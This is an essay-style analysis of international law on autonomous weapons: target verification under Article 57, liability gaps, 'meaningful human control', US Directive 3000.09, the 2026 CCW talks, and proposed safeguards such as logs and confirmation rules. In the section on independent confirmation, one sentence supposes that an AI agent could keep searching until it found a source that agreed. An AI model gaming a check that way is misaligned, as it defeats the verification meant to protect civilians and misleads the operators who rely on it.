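Under Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must verify its target as far as feasible. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, asks who does this when a weapon finds the target itself. Sari begins with how armies choose targets. Under NATO doctrine, staff narrow a long list of candidates in stages. They locate and describe each one, check the intelligence, assess whether an attack would be lawful, and rank the approved targets. The crew must then confirm that the object in front of them is the approved target.

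Sari does not expect a weapon to carry out this whole process by itself in the foreseeable future. At the other extreme, a missile sent to fixed coordinates selects nothing, because people have already chosen the target. The difficult cases lie in between. The crew of a Harpy chooses a type of radar and an area, and the weapon finds a particular radar that matches, so both take part in selecting the target.

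Sari divides verification into four steps. Attackers must gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the target is lawful, and confirm that they are about to hit the target they assessed. He reads the duty to verify as applying to the specific object, not its category. An attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives must still determine whether the shape under a drone's camera is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari therefore concludes that an attacker cannot fulfil the duty by launching a weapon to search for a category of target, because the duty continues until someone or something has identified the particular target.

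The ICRC, by contrast, holds that the people who use the weapon must complete the verification before launch and may never delegate legal assessments to a machine, as Sari describes its position. On that view, they could lawfully launch a searching weapon only if they already have good reason to believe that everything matching the profile is a lawful target. A Harpy searching for a type of radar that only the enemy's army uses might meet this condition, but a drone searching for trucks near a town would not.

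Sari's reading better fits Article 57, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked", but it creates a problem for liability. The duty binds people, and after launch only the weapon's sensors can supply the missing information. If the software then mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher, no person has made that error. The person who launched the weapon can still be judged on whether there were good grounds to trust the software with that task in that place, which again depends on what someone knew before launch.

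Software can also do its part of the task correctly without making the attack lawful. A drone may correctly recognise a propane tank, but its camera cannot show whether the tank serves an army, so in Zaporizhzhia people had to settle that question beforehand. If Kokhanovskyy described his drones accurately, they made no legal distinctions, and whether an attack was lawful depended on who was in the area.

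Proportionality is similarly difficult to assess at launch. Sari notes that people can do so only if they have fully verified the target by then. Someone who does not know which truck the drone will find cannot know who will be standing next to that truck, and can only estimate the danger to civilians across the whole search area.

### How long the check stays valid

The law sets no limit on how long a verification remains valid, and Boulanin and colleagues left that question open for assessments made before activation. Sari cites military manuals that treat verification as continuous. The British manual requires staff to keep reviewing target lists and gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves out. Under the Norwegian manual, attackers who lose sight of a person they intend to attack must identify that person again. A drone crew that loses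 its link loses sight of everyone, so it may be unable to meet this requirement if the weapon continues towards a person.

An invented example shows how quickly a check can become outdated. Suppose that observers confirm that a search area contains no civilian vehicles, and that civilian vehicles which the software would mistake for military ones then arrive at random, on average one every two hours. The chance that at least one has arrived after *t* hours, if the average rate is *r* per hour, is

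P = 1 − e^(−rt)

The chance is 8% after ten minutes and 39% after an hour. If such vehicles arrive only once every 100 hours, as they might on an abandoned stretch of the front, the chance after an hour is 1%. The person launching the weapon can therefore reduce the risk by choosing an emptier area or a shorter search.

Countries differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires that it be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Sari thinks the threshold shouldn't be fixed, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would do. This seems sensible, but it makes the limits harder to program. A commander who sets a drone to search for 30 minutes would have to predict both the advantage and the potential harm for that whole period.

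### Shells, cruise missiles and the duty to cancel

Armies have always used weapons that they cannot call back. A shell fired at a target 20 km away lands after about a minute, and nobody can stop it if a bus drives up in the meantime. A cruise missile flying 800 km at 880 km/h takes about 55 minutes. Some newer cruise missiles can receive a new target in flight, but others cannot, and jamming may block the message. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack has not made these weapons unlawful.

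The duty to cancel an attack arises only once an error becomes apparent, which may never happen if the weapon sends back no picture. An observer on a hill might notice a school bus in the search area but have no way to stop the drone. The law does not require the impossible, so neither the person who launched the drone nor the observer breaches the duty at that moment.

When the launcher knows beforehand that nobody will be able to intervene, the duty to choose means and methods with care matters more. If a drone with a working link is available and would serve the same purpose, choosing one without a link may itself be a breach. If there is no such drone, the launcher can still restrict the area and the search time, or program the weapon to abort if it finds no target.

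The duty to suspend an attack also applies when the attack consists of several launches. Russia, for example, sent its drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves. Commanders who learn from news reports or another drone's camera that one wave has hit civilians can hold back the next. A force that uses weapons without links therefore has good reason to inspect the result of one launch before it launches more, as the Ukrainians apparently did near Bakhmut.

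Drones of this kind are only partly comparable to older weapons. A shell or cruise missile usually goes to a place that someone has chosen, so planners can study that place and the people around it. Suppose that a missile endangers everyone within 50 m of its aim point, an area of about 0.008 km². A drone that searches 10 km² could strike anywhere in an area nearly 1,300 times as large. Although it will not attack everything there, and good software may ignore most civilian objects, the person who launches it has to know something about conditions across all 10 km² throughout the search.

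A missile can hit its planned target and still kill the wrong people. The Tomahawks that struck the school in Minab hit a location on the target list. Being able to recall them would have helped only if someone had discovered the mistake during the flight.

### Castellanos-Jankiewicz's enforcement gap

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that current law cannot deal adequately with attacks that nobody observes. He accepts that such an attack may violate the law of war, but his concern is enforcement. Once a drone is out of contact, only what people did before launch can matter for liability, and those people never saw the actual target. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills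 in a way that nobody foresaw. He adds that investigators cannot verify what a jammed drone detected.

Others, including Schmitt and Thurnher, hold that whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for it. According to Small Wars Journal, commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they employ, but investigators will have trouble reconstructing who decided what because such weapons may leave no operator logs or video.

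The two sides partly mean different things by responsibility. The defenders of existing law are right about state responsibility. A state is responsible for a launch by its armed forces, and if they failed to take feasible precautions, it has breached the law, and nobody has to prove what the drone's sensors detected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right about many criminal cases, but not all. A commander who sends a drone that attacks every vehicle into a busy town is practically certain to kill civilians, and not knowing which ones is a poor defence. The case is much weaker against a commander who knowingly takes a smaller risk, and a commander who carefully checks that an area is empty but kills civilians through bad luck has committed no crime.

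He asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia and answers that the operators had selected a category, not a victim. A prosecutor might not have to prove that anyone intended the deaths, because intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object is also a war crime under the Rome Statute, and the ICC has jurisdiction over war crimes committed in Ukraine. If the planners knew that the gas station served only civilians, they could be guilty even if the drone had killed nobody. If they sincerely believed that it supplied Ukrainian forces, they would have a defence of mistake of fact, just as a pilot with a video link would.

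Castellanos-Jankiewicz overstates the problem of evidence when he calls verification impossible. The Ukrainian experts say they read the terrain images and target types from a computer in the wreckage, and some drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. The attacker holds the best evidence after most remote strikes, but here the attacked side had the machine. It still lacked the orders and the planners' reasons for choosing the station. An onboard recording could preserve the camera's images, but it might burn with the drone.

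Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty with enforceable obligations for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. Company liability would need careful limits, because a maker of general-purpose computers has far less influence over an attack than a company that trains a weapon's software to recognise fuel tanks. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia does not sell its minicomputers in Russia, but that they are available through resellers.

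### No picture or a false one

An operator can correct the weapon's mistakes only with a working link and a picture that reveals them. On the town road in the earlier example, software flagged 9 military and about 20 civilian vehicles. An operator with a clear view who recognised three quarters of the mistakes would still approve strikes on about 5 civilian vehicles. If every flagged vehicle looked military on the screen, the operator would approve strikes on all 20 or so, as many as the weapon would attack without a link.

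A launch without a link over empty desert can be safer than an approved strike in a town. Unlike the misled operator, who believes that he or she is checking the target, the launcher knows that nobody will check it. This gives the launcher a clear reason to avoid the town road and use the weapon only on the desert track, where the same software would flag far fewer civilian vehicles. A commander who relies on an operator's approval may send the weapon into the town because the approval looks like a safeguard.

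In the same place, however, the launcher is less able to prevent a mistake than an operator who can still intervene. Someone may warn a misled operator in the last minute, as the screeners at Uruzgan could have done if anyone had passed on their message. The launcher may also have relied on false information, such as an old map that shows an inhabited village as abandoned, and has no chance to discover the error after launch.

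A court can compare what the misled operator believed about a minibus with the video, but the launcher can only defend the choice of weapon, target type, area and time. Because the launcher knew that nobody would see the target, a prosecutor can more easily show that he or she recognised a risk to civilians. An intention to attack the people who died is harder to prove, and without that proof the ICC may acquit.

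## Rules meant to make the human decision informed

After a strike, a court has to reconstruct what the person who operated or launched the weapon knew. Rules could also require in advance that this person know certain things, have time to consider them and leave a record. Diplomats, the Red Cross and the American military have written or proposed such rules. Most of these rules concern what people know about the weapon, and few concern what they know about the target.

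### Two phrases for the human role

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. States have never agreed on a definition. The standard usually requires adequate information, enough time to judge and intervene, and someone who can be held to account. Merely pressing a button when a computer gives the signal does not count as meaningful control.

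American policy requires weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the CCW expert group in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement need not mean manual control. An officer who launches a Harpy exercises judgement by choosing the area it searches and the type of radar it attacks, although nobody controls the weapon afterwards. Human Rights Watch (2023) faults the current American directive for keeping the ambiguous phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the 2012 version.

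Neither phrase sets any quantities, so armies could describe 20 seconds per target as either "appropriate" or "meaningful". *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper for the German parliament, the Bundestag, examines when a human's part in the decision amounts to control that is effective in fact and sufficient in law. Its criteria are information and an understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervention, and attribution of responsibility. A commander turning these criteria into an order would still have to decide how much information and how many minutes are enough.

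### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the idea more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted two conditions for machines from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

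The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One test is to ask whether changing a relevant fact would change the outcome. If "the system" includes the staff and their procedures, the World Central Kitchen strike fails this test, even though people made every decision. The convoy's approved movement plan was a strong reason not to fire, but it never reached the brigade, so it could not affect the decision.

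The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise his or her own moral responsibility for its effects. An operator unaware of the software's error rate does not meet this condition, but an engineer who knows it may, even without ever seeing a target.

The two conditions explain well why an approval can be meaningless, but they would be hard to apply as law. A court would need to know which facts are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. Tracing identifies someone who is morally responsible, but that person may lack the mens rea for any crime. The conditions also do not strictly require a human in the loop, since a weapon that reliably reacted to the right facts could satisfy the tracking condition better than a tired operator with a frozen picture.

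### Control that varies with the weapon and the setting

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the international law scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon. Requiring a deliberate human decision for every shot would leave ships unable to defend themselves against missiles that arrive within seconds, while requiring only a human veto would give operators too little control in towns. Whatever the weapon, they want humans to keep a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack, preserve the conditions for criminal responsibility, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives.

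Noel Sharkey described five levels of human control over attacks. At the strictest, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, software lists targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the software picks one target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the software picks the target and a person has only a limited time to veto it. At the lowest, the software attacks without any human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the stricter levels the default and permit lower ones only for exceptions that states have listed in an international agreement.

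The American approach also varies with the situation, but each state judges for itself what is appropriate. Amoroso and Tamburrini put the burden on those who want less human control, which seems right when nobody can predict a weapon's mistakes well. Their default does less to address bad data. The Uruzgan strike had the strictest level of human control, since people found the vehicles, watched them for hours and chose to attack without a recommendation from software.

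### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive has the most detailed rules in force among the texts discussed here. The president's 90-day deadline for updating it passed in early September 2026, but the January 2023 version still seems to be current.

The directive states that operators should be able to make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets, and sets three requirements for the interface. Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for example because it shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. All three requirements concern the weapon, so an interface could meet them while labelling a minibus full of civilians a "military vehicle".

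The directive limits how long a weapon may carry out attacks but does not guarantee its operator a minimum time to decide, even when the operator has a queue of recommendations to review. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input. This is useful when a drone is launched without a data link, because a drone that finds nothing in its area should not keep searching until it reaches a village.

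The record-keeping rules are similar. Relevant personnel must be able to audit the technologies and data sources. After a system's initial operational testing, the department collects data on it as the department's test director requires, and monitors changes in the surroundings and data inputs that could cause failures. An auditor could therefore find out that a program was trained on bad images. But the directive does not require anyone to save what the operator saw before a particular strike.

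The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets, need no such review. The directive covers only weapon systems, so software that just compiles target lists seems to fall outside it. The directive therefore gives less protection to an operator who relies on a recommendation than to an officer who launches an autonomous weapon.

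The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the main phrase into law by requiring the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Enacting the bill would make the requirement harder for a future defence secretary to drop but would not clarify it.

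### The experts' report of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the CCW expert group adopted the report on its last three years of work, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report sets out elements for a possible instrument and is not binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it the following week at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements require control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and specify how people exercise them. They also include measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Other measures cover responsibility and accountability.

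The rules mainly require people to know how the weapon will behave. This knowledge would help a commander choose between a town road and a desert track. It would help less at the moment of attack, when an operator may know the error rate and still be unable to see who is in the minibus. In den Bosch mentioned neither a minimum time for decisions nor a record of what the operator saw.

Earlier drafts had more detail. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* called for humans to make a legal assessment and for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks. The draft of July 2026 required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Of these, traceability is the closest to a duty to keep records, since investigators cannot trace a decision without data. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute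 and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also finds that the report does not reflect all the progress made, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The group made a late change to the drafts, replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to attach "human" to both nouns. With the new wording, a state might argue that software can exercise the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

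Türkiye interpreted the report narrowly before its adoption. According to the UN transcript of that session, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Türkiye also held that nothing in the report obliges a state to share source code or training data. If other states read the report the same way, it will not change what an operator has to know or make it easier for victims to learn how the software performed.

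In den Bosch also explained at that session which weapons the elements cover. The definition includes a weapon that chooses its targets within a category. A weapon seems to fall outside the definition if it attacks only a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The elements would then cover the swarm near Bakhmut but not the drone whose operator approves the wrong minibus.

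### What the Red Cross would add

In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep the July draft as a baseline and proposed two additions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

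Both proposals respond to a lack of information. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. A sensor can detect a human shape much more easily than a surrender. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons, and that armed groups would acquire or misuse them.

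The restriction to military objectives by nature deals with information that goes out of date. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target when someone checks it because it is carrying soldiers. If the bus returns to civilian use before the weapon arrives, it is protected again. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in the meantime. The December draft still contained this restriction, but the July draft did not.

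The main objection is military. An army that accepted both proposals would have to leave many lawful targets to weapons under direct human control, because soldiers travel in ordinary trucks and shelter in ordinary houses, which become military objectives only through their use. Direct human control is hardest to keep at the front, where jamming is common. After the November conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) argued again for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people.

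### The Review Conference of November 2026

The member states of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the report. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on new weapons, suggested 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028. It also reports that 163 states voted for a related United Nations resolution on 29 October.

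The conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold, a commentator who favours a treaty, describes the last night of talks. The proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

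The expert group has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The United States prefers voluntary norms and argues that existing law is sufficient. Russia also holds that the law of war applies fully to these weapons, and told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its form. Nobody disputes that existing law applies, but Article 57 requires "feasible" checks without specifying any. If each state chooses its own, one may require a second source while another accepts a label.

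States that want a treaty reply that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Austria warned that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and argued that more discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument. It maintains that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. This overstates current law, because a state is responsible for what its forces launch, even if no one could control it afterwards.

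The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and repeated its call for binding rules. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible for now. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could agree on a treaty sooner that way, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia would probably stay out.

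Armies can impose information rules by order, without waiting for a treaty. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, has published five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine on AI targeting does not yet include any. Five measures address the problem of bad data most directly. Unless states also change their criminal law, the main consequences of breaking any of these rules would be discipline for individuals and, if the rule was part of a treaty or the check it required was feasible under Article 57, state responsibility.

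### Minimum information before approval

An army could forbid operators to approve a strike until they have seen certain facts, such as the age of the picture, the date the target was last verified, the software's error rate in similar places, any conflicting source, and all protected sites and approved convoys nearby. Such a rule would help when the army has the information but fails to pass it on. In the World Central Kitchen case, the brigade would have seen the movement plan. At Minab, an old verification date might have prompted someone to check newer satellite images. The rule would not help if the entries were false, for instance if an old recording carried today's date.

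The rule would give a stronger defence to an operator who received everything on the list and still made a mistake. But an operator who read that the picture was three years old and fired anyway could no longer claim to have had no warning. Under the ICTY's reading of the Protocol, that warning could make the attack a crime of recklessness when it would otherwise be no crime, though the ICC would probably still acquit. If a named officer had to confirm each entry, investigators could also find out more easily who had left one blank.

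Some operators and commanders may prefer less information because it exposes them to blame, which is a reason to make the list compulsory. But whenever an entry is missing, a compulsory list would delay attacks and let targets escape. A long list would also encourage people to tick boxes without reading, so an army would do better to require a few facts that often change decisions.

### Time to decide

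A minimum review time for each target is meant to stop operators from approving recommendations routinely. In the earlier example, an operator received 120 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check took 15 minutes, so checking all of them would take 30 hours. The army would need four operators instead of one, or would have to limit itself to 32 targets per shift. Either change would be a heavy burden, but without one the army would only be pretending to check every target.

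A minimum delay of 15 minutes matters little when the target is a building. In that time, a car moving at 15 m per second travels 13.5 km and may reach a crowded market or disappear. Against an incoming missile, even a one-minute minimum could be fatal. A sensible rule would therefore set different times for fixed targets, moving targets and self-defence, and require a written reason for any exception.

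As the hours of blurred video at Uruzgan showed, extra time also helps only if it brings new evidence.

The rule would affect liability mainly by changing which checks count as "feasible". An operator with 15 minutes cannot claim, as one with 20 seconds can, that no further check was possible. The rule would also move responsibility up to commanders. A commander who demands 120 approvals per shift from one operator, when the rule permits only 32, has ordered a breach that the shift roster proves.

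### Independent confirmation

A rule that every target needs a second source addresses false labels and misread pictures. In the invented town with 10 fighters among 1,000 people, such a source raised the share of fighters among those selected from 15% to 77%. A third source with the same error rates, independent of the other two, would raise it further:

fighters selected = 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3

others selected = 990 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.12

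share who are fighters = 7.3 ÷ (7.3 + 0.12) ≈ 98%

The first line shows that requiring more sources means missing more fighters. The label alone finds 9 of the 10 fighters, two sources find 8.1, and three find 7.3. Independent sources are also scarce. A second drone may be busy elsewhere, and an informant who walks past a house to check it may be caught. Under time pressure, staff will be tempted to count an analyst who has watched the same video as a second source. The rule would have to define independence by where the data came from. It would also have to require staff to show sources that disagree, because an AI agent could otherwise keep searching until it found one that agreed.

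Confirmation protects a careful operator from liability because it is good evidence of a reasonable belief. An operator who does not check an available source has probably breached the duty to verify, and the state is responsible for that breach. A war crimes conviction would still depend on what the operator believed. In this respect, the measure does more to protect the people under the drone than to help a prosecutor, which is not a reason to reject it.

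### Logs of what the operator saw

A log provides evidence after a strike and helps prevent the same mistake from being repeated, but it cannot correct a false picture of the situation before the missile lands. To be useful, it has to save the video at the quality shown on screen, the labels, the messages, the spoken exchanges and the time of each action. The video that Binskin watched had no sound, and the Uruzgan transcripts ended almost two hours before the helicopters fired.

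Storage is a minor expense. A feed of 5 Mbit/s fills about 18 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift, which fits on a cheap memory card. Raw video from the aircraft's camera, at 1.5 Gbit/s, would fill about 5.4 terabytes, but it could not replace the log because it would show more than the operator saw. Secrecy is a greater concern, since anyone who read a captured or leaked log would learn what an army's sensors can and cannot detect. Operators may also be less frank in a chat that a prosecutor might read, and frank doubts are among the most useful messages.

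Logs don't change the legal standard, but they could change the outcome of more cases than any other measure. A log may help convict an operator who typed "looks like kids" and fired, or clear one whose screen showed only a blurred vehicle. Logs can also alert commanders to a recurring fault, after which they can no longer plead ignorance of it. All this depends on who may read the log. If it stays with the unit that carried out the strike, the victims' families will be no better off. An army could instead give a sealed copy to an inspector outside the chain of command, who could examine it without publishing it.

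A drone without a communications link has no operator's screen to record, so a log of the launch would have to save the target profile, the search area, the time limit and the information that the person launching it relied on. Unlike a recording on board, this log would survive the explosion.

### Limits on targets and places

An army can also avoid decisions for which nobody will have good information. In the earlier example of the town road and the desert track, banning the program from the town would prevent about 98% of the mistaken strikes, but also half of the correct ones. No other measure on this list prevents so many mistakes without requiring a better picture or a more attentive operator. The Red Cross restriction to objectives that are military by nature would also have ruled out sending an autonomous drone to find propane tanks at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia.

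Limiting where the weapons may be used would put an army at a serious military disadvantage if its enemy operates in towns, and would give the enemy one more reason to go there. Such a limit also requires current maps. If a village has moved, or refugees have camped beside a desert track, civilians may be in danger inside the permitted area.

Limits on where a weapon may be used make responsibility easier to prove than the other measures. Investigators can compare the place of the strike with the permitted area, without having to find out what anyone saw or believed. A commander who knowingly sends the weapon into a forbidden town breaches an order, and the breach is evidence that the commander recognised the danger. A commander who was misled about the boundary has the same defence of honest mistake as an operator who was misled about a target.

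The international proposals would apply these limits only to autonomous weapons. The people who approved the strikes in Uruzgan and Gaza, and probably in Minab, could still have struck the same places. An army that wanted to protect civilians from its operators' mistakes would have to extend the limits to targets that software recommends and people approve, for example by rejecting recommended strikes on vehicles in towns unless someone on the ground has confirmed who is inside.
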